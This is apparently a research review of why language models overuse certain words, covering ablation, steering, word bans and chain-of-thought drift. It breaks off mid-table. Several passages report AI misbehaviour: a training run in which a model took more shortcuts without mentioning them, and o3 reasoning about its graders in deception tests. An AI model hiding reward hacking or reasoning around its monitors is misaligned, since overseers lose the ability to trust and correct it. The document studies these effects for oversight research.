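The table below gives the expected results for "load-bearing" on a task that requires the idea of dependence, such as reviewing code. Synonyms include phrases like "everything else relies on this".

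| Explanation | Feature removed | Word's rate | Synonyms' rate | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent semantic need | Concept | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Frequent semantic need | Say-the-word | Falls | Rises to match | Unchanged |
| Compact label | Concept | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Compact label | Say-the-word | Falls | Rises, in longer phrases | Falls slightly, or a lot in reasoning |
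| Reward or data that tied the word to the idea | Concept | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Reward or data that tied the word to the idea | Say-the-word | Falls | Rises to match | Unchanged |
| Reward, data, spandrel or drift that produces the word without the idea | Concept | Hardly changes | Falls | Falls |
| Reward, data, spandrel or drift that produces the word without the idea | Say-the-word | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged or falls slightly |
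| Filler that helps the model reset | Concept | Hardly changes | Falls | Falls |
| Filler that helps the model reset | Say-the-word | Falls | Unchanged, though other filler may increase | Falls in long reasoning |

Removing the concept feature lowers performance under every explanation of the overuse, because the task requires the concept regardless. The drop therefore doesn't distinguish between the explanations. It is more useful to test whether the model still uses the word without the concept feature, and whether it switches to synonyms without the say-the-word feature.

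Ablation should give the same result whether a model uses a word often because it frequently needs to express the idea or because a reward tied the word to the idea. In both cases, the word expresses a real idea and a synonym could replace it. The cases differ in how the model came to use the word so often, but ablation only tests what the word does now. Counting how often people and the model need the idea is a better way to tell them apart.

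Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, give examples that resemble both kinds of removal, using public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. The model originally completed a sentence about a Brazilian crop at Swedish breakfasts with "100% Arabica coffee". When they suppressed a coffee feature in a middle layer, it wrote "100% natural" and went on to describe a high-protein product, so the idea of coffee had disappeared along with the word.

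A late-layer feature was also labelled "references to coffee", but it was active on "coffin" too. Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally wrote "coffin" next. With the feature suppressed, it wrote "casket". The model expressed the same idea with a synonym, as the table predicts for a say-the-word feature.

Suppressing a third feature, for "exposure", changed a sentence about adjusting the exposure of a photograph into one about changing the "way a picture looks". The replacement is longer and vaguer, as expected if "exposure" is a compact label. These are single examples with different prompts and strengths, so they illustrate the patterns but don't show how common they are.

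### Two features for "green"

A researcher has to choose the right feature before removing it, and a feature's label may not be enough to identify it. The two "green" features in Anthropic's May 2026 experiment were activated most by similar passages and directly raised the scores of similar words, which are the two usual ways of describing a feature. They were also in similar middle layers and active on the same token of the prompt about the colour of grass, but only one affected the answer.

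The two features differed in which later features they influenced. Anthropic ranked these later features by the strength of the connection, weighted by how the earlier and later features are active together in real text. The feature that changed the answer fed into features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one for saying "green". The other fed into features for predicting the digits of hexadecimal colour codes, which explains why suppressing it changed the model's code for green from 00FF00 to 0000FF.

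Anthropic then tested whether information about later features helps predict which feature matters. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five features that looked similar. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when it was suppressed. One group had three features that seemed to be about blue. Their connections to later features suggested that one represented colours in general, another the set of red, green and blue, and the third the name "blue". Only suppressing the third changed the model's answer about the colour of a sapphire.

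Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to change the answer. The researchers varied the order of the features and scored each ranking as

(position of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 means that the correct feature came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
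| Those passages and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than chance when given only the usual descriptions. Its score of 0.446 corresponds to an average position of 2.8 out of five for the correct feature, compared with 3 for random guessing. Adding the later features improved the average to 2.4. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

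Labels mislead because the most activating passages mainly show what a feature responds to, while the list of promoted words doesn't account for what later layers do. Ronge and colleagues point to the same problem in earlier Anthropic work on Claude 3 Sonnet, where an estimate of a feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of ablating it much better than the strength of its activity did.

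The label "load-bearing" could be given to a feature that activates when the model reads the word in a text about houses, a feature that detects when one thing depends on another, or a feature that makes the model write the word. A researcher who suppressed only the first might wrongly conclude that the model's features for the word have no effect. Testing each candidate feature on code, arguments and texts about buildings would reduce that risk.

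### Features found through reasoning words

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) started from characteristic words and looked for features behind them that affect performance. They studied a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. To find words typical of R1's reasoning, they compared it with formal solutions to the same problems and filtered out words that are very common in books. From the rest, they chose ten that express uncertainty, reflection or exploration, such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively".

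They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features and gave each feature a ReasonScore:

ReasonScore = a × H^0.7 − b

Here *a* is the feature's share of all feature activity near the ten words, from two tokens before to three after, and *b* is its share elsewhere. *H* measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread across the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all ten equally. A feature active equally on only two of them has an *H* of 0.30, which reduces the first term to 43% of its value. The score favours features that respond to several reasoning words over those tied to just one.

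The researchers examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered the model by adding each of these at twice its highest observed strength. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference and eight lowered it by up to four points.

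Galichin and colleagues tested the nine best features, plus one that shortened the reasoning, on two more benchmarks: the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These are the results for three of them, using the most common answer from four attempts:

| Feature added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Thousands of reasoning tokens, in the same order |
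|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12.4, 3.9, 7.9 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14.1, 4.7, 9.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12.0, 3.6, 7.5 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11.1, 3.4, 6.7 |

Feature 16778 made the reasoning 14% to 21% longer and improved every score slightly. But feature 61104 gave the largest gain on AIME while making the reasoning shorter, so the improvements don't simply come from more text. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain of 13.4 points is four more correct answers. The gains on MATH-500 are probably inflated too, because the researchers also used it to select the features. The table compares steered models with an unsteered one, and steering in a random direction with equal strength would be a stricter comparison.

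Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in the base model. They trained an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B's activations on ordinary web text, then continued training it on different combinations of model and text. They counted one of the 46 features as present if the new autoencoder had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

| Model and text | Share of the 46 features found |
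|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning text | 60% or 51%, depending on the order of training |

The 4% result for the base model is the best evidence that training created the features, because that model was tested on the kind of text that should activate them. But the method easily misses features. On ordinary text, it found none in the reasoning model, where the researchers had already found all 46. Even with the right model and text, it missed at least 40% of them, so the base model may also have had some of these features.

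*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that features like these may detect words that accompany reasoning. Its theoretical argument starts from the penalty that makes an autoencoder use few features. Suppose reasoning text contains a constant cue, such as "wait", with strength 1 in one direction. The rest of the reasoning varies in wording and spreads across 100 directions, with strength of about 0.1 in each. A penalty that subtracts 0.2 from every strength, with a minimum of zero, reduces the cue to 0.8 and a typical component of the rest to zero. A feature that seems to represent dependence could likewise be detecting only the word "load-bearing".

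In each of several models, Ma and colleagues selected 100 features that were much more active on reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into non-reasoning text. This significantly increased the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and data. For 248 of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

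This doesn't directly refute Galichin and colleagues. Ma and colleagues used the same autoencoder in part of their study but selected its features differently, and they concede that several features together might represent reasoning. In their small steering test on another model, none of the three features they steered improved accuracy, and one reduced the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%. They also point out that strengthening a feature for "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often, which may improve its answers even if the feature represents only the word. A performance gain is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents a concept. Inserting "load-bearing" into a text about breakfast, and paraphrasing a text about dependence without the word, would be more direct tests.

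### Seeing what replaces a banned word

Anyone who can control a model's output probabilities can remove a word without finding its feature. The word probably reflects a learned concept if synonyms take its place, and a training artefact if nothing does.

In the example from the section on counting, the model needs the idea 200 times per 10,000 paragraphs and uses "load-bearing" for half of those occasions. Suppose it also makes 49 stray uses. Banning the word removes 149 uses, but synonyms increase only from 100 to 200. The replacement rate is

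(increase in synonyms) / (decrease in the word) = 100/149 ≈ 67%

and the remaining third corresponds to the stray uses. But this is an ideal case, because a model may fill a gap in a sentence even when it doesn't need the idea.

The effect of banning a word depends on how the ban works. *Don't Say It!* (2026) presents two methods in a study of models playing Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. One method sets the probability of every token that could begin a forbidden word or its inflected forms to zero. This forces the model to paraphrase, but it can also block unrelated words that share a root. The other method lets the model write a forbidden word, then goes back to the word's first token and makes the model choose a different one.

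*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) used a similar form of backtracking on thousands of overused words and phrases. The method multiplies the probability of a phrase's first token by 10^(−10s), where s sets the strength of the ban. With s at 0.2, the probability falls to a hundredth of its original value. In an essay on weaving, the probability of "Tapestry" after "The art of" would fall from 0.99 to 0.0099, but the next candidate, "Mural", has a probability of only 0.0005. A rule that excludes tokens much less likely than the top candidate removes "Mural", so the model still writes "Tapestry". This soft ban allows an overused word where the model has no good alternative. However, a very strong tic would survive too, because the tic itself can make the model assign every alternative a low probability.

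Backtracking also keeps the start of the sentence. If the model has written "This is a" and "load-bearing" is then removed, the grammar still requires a noun or adjective, so the model may write "crucial" even though the paragraph didn't call for either word. The replacement would then reflect grammar rather than a need for that meaning. Letting the model rewrite the whole paragraph under the ban would avoid this. The researcher would also have to count related forms such as "bears the load", since Paech and colleagues note that models can evade bans by slightly changing a word's spelling or form.

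The test also can't rule out a training artefact when the model replaces every use of a banned word with a synonym. The replacements show that the text needs the idea, but the model's preference for one word may still be an artefact. For example, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common in stories by Gemma 3 12B as in human text. If a ban makes the model call its princess "Nadia" instead, the story needed a name, but it didn't have to be "Elara".

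### What suppression does to quality

Paech and colleagues tested four ways of suppressing Gemma's overused expressions. Two act while the model writes, either by banning the first token of each expression or by backtracking. The other two retrain the model, one with direct preference optimisation and the other with a method they call final token preference optimisation. This method raises the scores of several alternatives at the point where the expression would begin, while keeping the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. GPT-5 rated the writing and gave the original model's writing a score of 67.8.

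| Method | Reduction in overused expressions | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 100% | Above the original |
| Final token preference optimisation | 83–92% | 67.3–68.9 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 81–82% | 54.6–63.0 |
| Banning first tokens | – | Down to 28 with 8,000 expressions |

After final token preference optimisation with lists of 2,000 to 8,000 expressions, accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed between 87.6% and 88.9%, compared with 88.8% for the original model. Most of the expressions therefore contributed little that this test could detect, which fits a tic or an arbitrary choice between synonyms better than a compact label.

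A loss of quality after a ban may also come from the method. Direct preference optimisation used the same training pairs as the gentler method but damaged quality much more. When the researchers removed a safeguard that stops training once the alternatives are clearly more likely, suppression rose from 85% to 98%, but quality fell from 67.9 to 19.6. A researcher who tried only that version might conclude that the model needed its overused words.

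These are averages over thousands of expressions in creative writing, so a few useful expressions could go unnoticed. Models rated the quality, and Paech and colleagues call for human ratings and for tests in other domains. For "load-bearing", a better test would be whether engineers find the same faults, as quickly, when they read code reviews written with the word banned.

Studies of words such as "wait" and "hmm" in chains of thought measure function more directly, because researchers can check the answers. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned these words and others, including "but", "maybe" and "check". With the ban, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 68.0% on AIME 2025, up from 66.7%, and wrote 31% less. In one example, another model still checked its work without the words that usually signal checking. It rejected a false solution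 and verified the correct one, but no longer derived the same result five times.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) supports this, reporting about the same accuracy on MATH-500 and responses roughly 1,000 tokens shorter when similar words were penalised. But Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, found that banning words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait" clearly reduced accuracy in mathematics, while banning the same number of randomly chosen tokens had little effect. However, the model may use those random tokens less often, and banning a token it rarely writes would change almost nothing.

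The way a model learned the words may explain part of the disagreement. Most of the models Qian and colleagues studied were trained to reason by imitating another model's examples. Wang and colleagues found that three Qwen3 models trained this way lost more than 12 percentage points on AIME 2025 under the ban, while a version trained with reinforcement learning lost less than three. Those three models were also smaller, with 4 to 14 billion parameters compared with 32 billion, so size could have contributed.

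The loss complicates the prediction that a word learned by imitation can be removed without hurting performance. A model may come to rely on a word it copied, perhaps because the next steps in its training examples usually followed that word. The same word can also matter in some places and not in others. According to *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), banning "wait" only where the model gave it a low probability shortened the output without hurting performance. Those uses often introduced a check that only confirmed what the model had already written.

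### Fragile steering and hidden compensation

The result of steering can depend on its strength. When Ronge and colleagues slightly strengthened a tennis feature, Llama's answer about its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at twice that strength. With a feature for coffee's effects on health, its answer about its favourite drink was coffee at a strength of 5 but tea at 6 and 8, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. They fixed the random seed, so some of these changes may be due to chance in sampling. Repeating each test with many seeds and several strengths would show whether the word's rate changes steadily with the feature.

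When a researcher removes a feature, other parts of the model may compensate. Suppose two features each add 3 to the logit of "load-bearing". Removing one should divide the word's odds by about 20, but if the other then adds 5 instead of 3, the odds fall only by a factor of 2.7. The researcher could mistake an important feature for a minor one. Removing both at once would reveal the overlap, if the researcher knows about both.

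An ablation can also exaggerate a feature's importance by producing activity that never occurred in training. For example, setting a feature to zero is unusual if it is normally somewhat active in every sentence. A milder test replaces the feature's activity with its value from a similar sentence that doesn't call for the idea. If performance falls when the feature is set to zero but not after this replacement, the unfamiliar activity probably caused the drop.

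Training a model to stop using a word can leave the behaviour behind it in place. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Similarly, a model trained not to write "load-bearing" might keep making unsupported claims that everything depends on one part, using other words that nobody is counting.

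## Words that change meaning in a model's reasoning text

The chain of thought of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 contains evidence for both explanations. During reinforcement learning, o3 began to use "scoreboard" and a few other ordinary nouns to refer to whatever was monitoring or grading it, which suggests a learned meaning. It also wrote "marinade" thousands of times as often as people do, often in passages that nobody can make sense of, which looks more like a training artefact.

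### New words for the grader

The best evidence for a learned meaning comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined checkpoints from part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They used five tests of deceptive behaviour from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In one test the model plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in another a supervisor's demands tempt it to falsify a log.

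They classified uses of four words ("reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator") by whether they referred to something outside the test's story. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a "scoreboard" showing the players' points would be part of the story, but one that grades the model's behaviour would be outside it. o3 rarely used these words at early checkpoints. At later ones, it used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story.

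The extra uses of "scoreboard" concentrated on grading, which suggests that o3 had connected the word to an idea. If training had raised the word's score in every context, we would not expect that concentration. Words used in this way can be hard to find. "Marinade" stands out in any count of word frequencies, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot words like "aggregator".

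But a larger share of uses about grading doesn't prove that a word's meaning has changed, because o3 was also reasoning about grading more often. Suppose 1% of its passages concern grading, and it uses "scoreboard" in 5% of those passages and, in the ordinary sense, in 0.05% of the others. In 100,000 passages, it uses the word about 100 times, half of them about grading. If 20% of its passages later concern grading and both rates stay the same, it uses the word 1,040 times, 96% of them about grading. The word is then ten times as common and its main sense seems to have changed, but the only difference is how often o3 reasons about grading.

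Distinguishing these possibilities would require knowing how often o3 chose each word for the same idea, which OpenAI's post does not report. If o3 increasingly wrote "scoreboard" where it had once written "grader", it would have adopted a new word for the same idea. All five tests could also prompt the model to reason about being watched, so a labeller might be too quick to read an ambiguous "aggregator" as a grader. Labelling the same words in ordinary mathematics and programming tasks would show whether o3 also uses the new sense outside these tests.

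Some of the four words are better evidence than others. "Reward" is the standard term for feedback in reinforcement learning. "Watchers" is close to its dictionary meaning, and one commenter on 1a3orn's essay thought that anyone who had to write down their thoughts would consider that someone might read them. An "aggregator" is normally a service that collects material from many sources, so using it for a grader is a larger change in meaning.

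"Redwood" changed in a different way. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but o3 used its name for almost anything related to safety or evaluation, much as some people call any vacuum cleaner a hoover. In the five tests, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". The meaning varied but mostly concerned deception, evaluation or alignment. Some uses referred to similar tasks that o3 seemed to remember but may have invented. The model probably linked the name to these subjects while learning to predict text, then came to use it more broadly because of reinforcement learning.

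"Myself" is harder to classify. In one transcript, o3 wrote "Myself as ChatGPT may circumvent that". Schoen thinks the model often uses the word for the voice in its chain of thought, rather than the ChatGPT that users see. Other readers found it interchangeable with "I". If Schoen is right, "Myself" should be most common where the model contrasts its private reasoning with its public answer.

### "Marinade" and other repeated words

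Words such as "marinade", "disclaim", "vantage" and "illusions" are easy to find because o3 sometimes repeats them in long runs. If people write "marinade" once per million words, 1a3orn's rates imply that o3 wrote it about once every 120 words on science puzzles and once every 144 on alignment puzzles.

As 1a3orn argued, these figures count against deliberate concealment. They also count against a meaning connected to oversight, like the one "scoreboard" acquired, because a word with such a meaning should be more common on alignment puzzles. Neither set of puzzles is likely to involve much cooking, so the ordinary meaning can't explain the overuse either. But the figures don't rule out a meaning useful for reasoning on any subject. On a chemistry problem, o3 wrote "Let's marinade" between steps, which could be a confused way of saying "let's think it over".

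The context in which a word occurs gives more information than how often it occurs. In transcripts from one test for deliberate underperformance, "marinade" occurred 114 times, and 100 of those were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". A word that almost always occurs in the same phrase is unlikely to have been chosen for its own meaning. The model may have learned the whole phrase as a unit, in which case "marinade" may have no more separate meaning than "kit" has in "kit and caboodle".

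"Overshadow" and "disclaim" have more varied uses. In one passage, o3 wrote that a developer's instruction "overshadows" the user's because developers outrank users, so the word meant something like "overrides". In another, it wrote "They disclaim" before quoting a warning. Both uses are grammatical and make sense. But o3 also wrote "disclaim" over and over in passages with no recognisable meaning, so a single label for the word would be wrong.

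Researchers can also check whether other forms of the word become more common. In the tokeniser that o3 appears to use, "overshadow" with a space before it is a single token, while "overshadows" is made up of three other tokens. If training raised the score of only the "overshadow" token, "overshadows" should not become more common. If the model learned a new sense of the word, both forms should become more common where that sense fits. Researchers would need to compare the rates across checkpoints, because "overshadows" was already an ordinary English word.

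Strange words can also begin as sampling accidents. A program that draws tokens at random occasionally picks one to which the model gave an extremely low probability. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes brief runs of such tokens in a model's chain of thought. They were unrelated to the preceding text and mostly didn't affect what followed. The developers flagged a token if it was rare and its log probability was at least 2 below what it would have been if every token were equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that cutoff is a probability of about 1.4 in a million.

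These accidents can turn into habits. According to the report, some attempts containing gibberish succeeded, and rewarding them was likely to reinforce the gibberish. Schoen, commenting on 1a3orn's essay, quoted a similar observation from Meta's report on its Code World Model that gibberish usually lowered rewards and declined early in reinforcement learning, but could increase later when a few successful attempts contained it. Spandrels arise from the same credit problem. OpenAI could check the probability o3 assigns to "marinade" just before writing it. A high probability would mean that the word is now a habit, even if it began as an accident.

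Reinforcement learning may have given some words in o3's reasoning new meanings, and later safety training may have made others repeat for no useful reason. Schoen compared transcripts from before and after safety training and reported that "Redwood" and "Myself" were already common beforehand, but long repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer. Schoen concluded that safety training, which included training on example reasoning, had caused most of the repetition. OpenAI has released only a few of the earlier transcripts, so outsiders can't measure the change.

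### Showing o3 its own words

In an informal test, a user of the forum LessWrong inserted some of o3's odd words into a request for a sudoku puzzle, in phrases such as "marinade disclaim illusions" and "they disclaim vantage overshadow overshadow". In its chain of thought, o3 went straight to the puzzle without mentioning them. When the user replaced them with other words, including "glitch quantum glitch syntax", o3 remarked on the phrase and concluded it was probably a stylistic choice.

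The user suggested that o3's odd words might be padding that slightly shifts the model's internal activity but has no meaning. That would make them closer to filler than to a private vocabulary. But the choice of replacement words could also explain the result. A puzzle could plausibly have a "glitch" theme, so o3 had some reason to treat the word as a possible request for one. "Disclaim" suggests no theme, and models see plenty of stray text in training and learn to ignore it.

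A second user repeated the test and got a less clear result. Given the same "glitch" prompt, o3 referred only to "a more glitchy feel". When the prompt used near-synonyms of o3's odd words, such as "renounce", "sauce" and "visions", o3 briefly mentioned "renouncing references", which the user hadn't asked for. Both users had only a few responses and could see only OpenAI's summaries of the chain of thought. A proper test would need many requests, replacement words matched for frequency and part of speech, and the full chain of thought.

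Another user asked o3 about a string of eight of its odd words. o3 counted their letters, tried ciphers and looked for hidden phrases. Then it began producing the same words and wrote one 14-word sequence 14 times, without mentioning the connection. This suggests that the model can't explain the words, but they could still have a function. A model may process a word differently in a user's message than in its own reasoning, and people use many words they would struggle to define.

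### Removing unreadable reasoning

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose tested whether models use the strange text in their reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports that removing the unreadable parts considerably reduced performance in Jose's test. Before publishing the study, Jose had expected a smaller loss. The result suggests that the models used the text, but the removed parts may also have contained useful numbers or partial conclusions among the nonsense, and removing them left the models with unfamiliar text to continue from.

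Jose also used resampling, which avoids editing the text. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each of 100 questions, and Jose checked whether the more readable ones led to correct answers more often. Overall, readability correlated very little with correctness, though it correlated positively on many questions and negatively on many others. A few such differences would arise by chance with 100 questions.

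These results are compatible because removal tests whether the model uses the words it wrote, while resampling tests whether it needed to write that way. A model may rely on a strange passage once it has written it, but do just as well on another attempt in plain English. Similarly, deleting a person's private abbreviations from a page of working would make the rest hard to follow, although the person could have solved the problem without them.

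However, some of the unreadable text may not have come from training. Jose used DeepSeek's R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies running open models. A misconfigured server can make a model write unrelated words in both its reasoning and its final answer. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) repeated the R1 experiment on another company's server, with the same code and 100 difficult science questions. GPT-4o again scored how hard each chain of thought was to read.

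| Server | Average illegibility score | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon, original experiment | 4.31 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita, repeat | 2.28 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

None of the new chains of thought scored above 5, while Jose reported that 29.4% of the originals scored above 7. On the questions that had produced the least readable text, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new ones. This probably exaggerates the difference, because nostalgebraist chose those questions for their bad original attempts, and some would have improved on a second attempt on the same server. But the new answers were also more accurate across all 100 questions, so the readable version of R1 is unlikely to have been the faulty one.

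Jose accepted that bad servers had contaminated the results and that the paper did not support some of its claims. Jose still thought the removal and resampling results were interesting, and that the results for Alibaba's Qwen models might depend less on the server. Jose added that unreadable reasoning could help a model even if readable reasoning would help more. nostalgebraist agreed that the repeat had not tested this, but suspected that the gibberish from the original server was of little use.

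*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes difficulties in reproducing unreadable reasoning in open models and the limits of using an AI judge to detect it. Judges can disagree with one another or penalise Chinese words that make sense in context. The researcher also gave QwQ-32B complete chains of thought to answer from. The model answered correctly more often from less readable ones, but the effect disappeared after accounting for their length.

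To test whether the odd words only give the model more steps of computation, future experiments could replace them with unrelated text of the same length. Sullivan and Koller did this with whole chains of thought in small models, replacing each chain with one of similar length written for a different question. In one Llama run, the probability of the model's original answer fell by an average of 0.69, so extra tokens alone could not produce that answer. An experiment on o3 would have to replace only the "marinade" passages.

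### Whether meaning drifts by default

In 2026, researchers on LessWrong disagreed about whether words change meaning by default when training rewards only the final answer. Schoen argued that they do unless developers take steps to prevent it. Sceptics thought the outcome depends on details such as the example reasoning a model sees first. Neither side thought models were inventing an entirely new language, and both doubted that o3's long repetitions were useful.

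The sceptics' most detailed evidence came from DeepSeek V3.2. On logic puzzles, its sentences became shorter as it reasoned, and it left out verbs and the spaces after commas. This shorthand often saved no tokens, although DeepSeek's training gave longer reasoning slightly less reward and so could have encouraged a more efficient language. The model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", which each take two tokens instead of one. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 when a reader wrote the words out in full.

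The model also made mistakes that people make when typing. In a Chinese phrase meaning "also don't know", it used the wrong character for the last syllable. The right and wrong characters are both pronounced *dào*, so someone typing Chinese phonetically could easily choose the wrong one. The mistake suggests that the model was imitating people's hurried notes rather than inventing a code. Some apparent drift may therefore be a shift towards a style of human writing already present in the base training text, with the words keeping their meanings.

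Schoen replied that this evidence concerned a different claim, because words can change meaning without becoming more efficient or forming a new language, as "watchers" and "scoreboard" had in o3. The odd words were also too common to dismiss as selected examples. On science questions, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as in web text. Sceptics answered that a little new jargon was unsurprising, and that other companies' models had remained much easier to read even when more capable than o3.

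The disagreement depends partly on how to interpret models whose reasoning is readable. Claude's reasoning is mostly in ordinary English, but this is poor evidence that reinforcement learning leaves meanings alone when training puts no pressure on the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes incidents in which Anthropic's training put such pressure on Claude's chain of thought, and warns that later models could partly inherit the effects if they learn from the earlier models' reasoning.

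The same argument can make Schoen's position hard to test. If unreadable reasoning counts as evidence for it, and readable reasoning can be attributed to developers' unknown precautions, no observation of a released model can count against it. The sceptics raised this good objection, but their own position is also hard to test, because they can attribute any model's unreadable reasoning to a flaw in its training. To settle the matter, someone would have to train copies of a model that differ only in the pressure on the chain of thought, then track what particular words refer to.

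### A newer test in small models

Sullivan and Koller took a step in that direction in October 2026. They first proved that a reward for correct answers alone sets no limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas training on example answers does. They measured drift as

LD = average over prompts of Σ P(t) log[P(t)/π(t)]

where t is a chain of thought with its answer, P(t) is its probability in human language and π(t) is its probability under the model. The first result shows that drift is possible, but not that it will happen, since a reward that ignores the wording also gives the model no reason to change it.

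Sullivan and Koller also proved that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift includes the answers, so this isn't strong evidence that better reasoning needs stranger language. Suppose people who write a certain chain of thought reach the right answer 90% of the time. If a model writes the same chain but is wrong only once in a million attempts, its drift is about 1.06. At one error in a trillion, it is about 2.44, although no word of the reasoning has changed. They acknowledge that the answers alone can produce the drift in their proof, and argue that the same reasoning would then have a different interpretation. But the reasoning could also be a correct argument that people sometimes fail to follow.

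Their experiment is more relevant to word meanings. They trained base versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. They trained one group of models on example solutions and another with reinforcement learning, running each method five times per model. They then gave three other models increasing portions of each chain of thought, without the question, and had them predict the trained model's answer.

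For Llama and Gemma, readers found the reasoning from reinforcement learning harder to follow. The area under the curve of differences in their scores was −0.24 for Llama and −0.17 for Gemma, where a negative number means reinforcement learning did worse. For Qwen it was 0.02, almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how much each model had to learn. The base version of Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and it improved mostly by learning to stop after the answer. Llama and Gemma could solve very few, so they had to learn new behaviour, and their language changed as a side effect.

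With only three models, other differences between them could explain the pattern. The score also depends on when the answer becomes guessable, so a chain of thought that does its main calculation late scores as less readable even if every word is ordinary. But in one transcript, the Llama model did change what a phrase referred to. The question was about a dog's grooming, which cost $100 before a 30% discount. The model wrote "The cost of the dog is $100", using "the dog" to mean the grooming, then subtracted the discount and correctly answered $70. The reward gave the model no incentive to correct this wording.

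*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) supports the broader point that rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that an outside reader can verify the reasoning or that the answer depends on it. Both properties improved during reinforcement learning when the model had first learned from examples. This fits both the sceptics' view that a model's starting point matters and Schoen's view that readable reasoning needs some help from developers.

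Sullivan and Koller also had models read reasoning from other runs of the same model. Llama and Gemma runs trained with reinforcement learning were worse at understanding one another's reasoning than runs trained on examples were, which suggests that each had drifted differently. If large models behave similarly, two that independently learned to reason should rarely adopt the same odd word. An excerpt from GPT-5's reasoning contains "illusions", one of o3's repeated words, so GPT-5 probably got it from o3 or from something the two models share. The word's appearance in both models would then count as a single piece of evidence about drift.

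## The case of "load-bearing" and "seam"

In 2026, many Claude users complained about "load-bearing" and "seam". These words are harder to judge than o3's "marinade" because they usually make sense in context and were technical terms before Claude used them.

### How often the words appear

*Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) reports the most direct count of "load-bearing", by a single user who found 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 and 12.0 in Opus 4.7, a 24-fold increase. Someone filed a bug report about the word on 26 April, ten days after Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Jadhav calls one person's count a thin basis for the figure but considers the complaints consistent enough to put the jump itself beyond doubt. The ratio is sensitive to the lower rate, which is only one use every 20,000 words. If the sample were 40,000 words, two more uses by Opus 4.6 would have halved the ratio.

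Louis Abraham's analysis of GitHub, which Gruber cited, groups descriptions of pull requests (proposed code changes) by their overall vocabulary, so its fastest-growing group could have spread even if "load-bearing" had stayed rare within it. Abraham has cautioned that the project doesn't track Claude, which would require descriptions whose author is known.

For "seam", Pfaffenberger, in *Linguistic drift at the frontier*, had Claude Fable 5.1 search GitHub for pull requests that mention the word. It found 8,149 from 2025 and 685,143 from 2026 up to 2 September, or about 125 times as many per day. These are raw counts, so they also reflect growth in the number of pull requests, and they include every sense of "seam". Pfaffenberger then checked which coding tools the 2026 pull requests named:

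| Tool named | Share of pull requests with "seam" | Share of all pull requests | Ratio |
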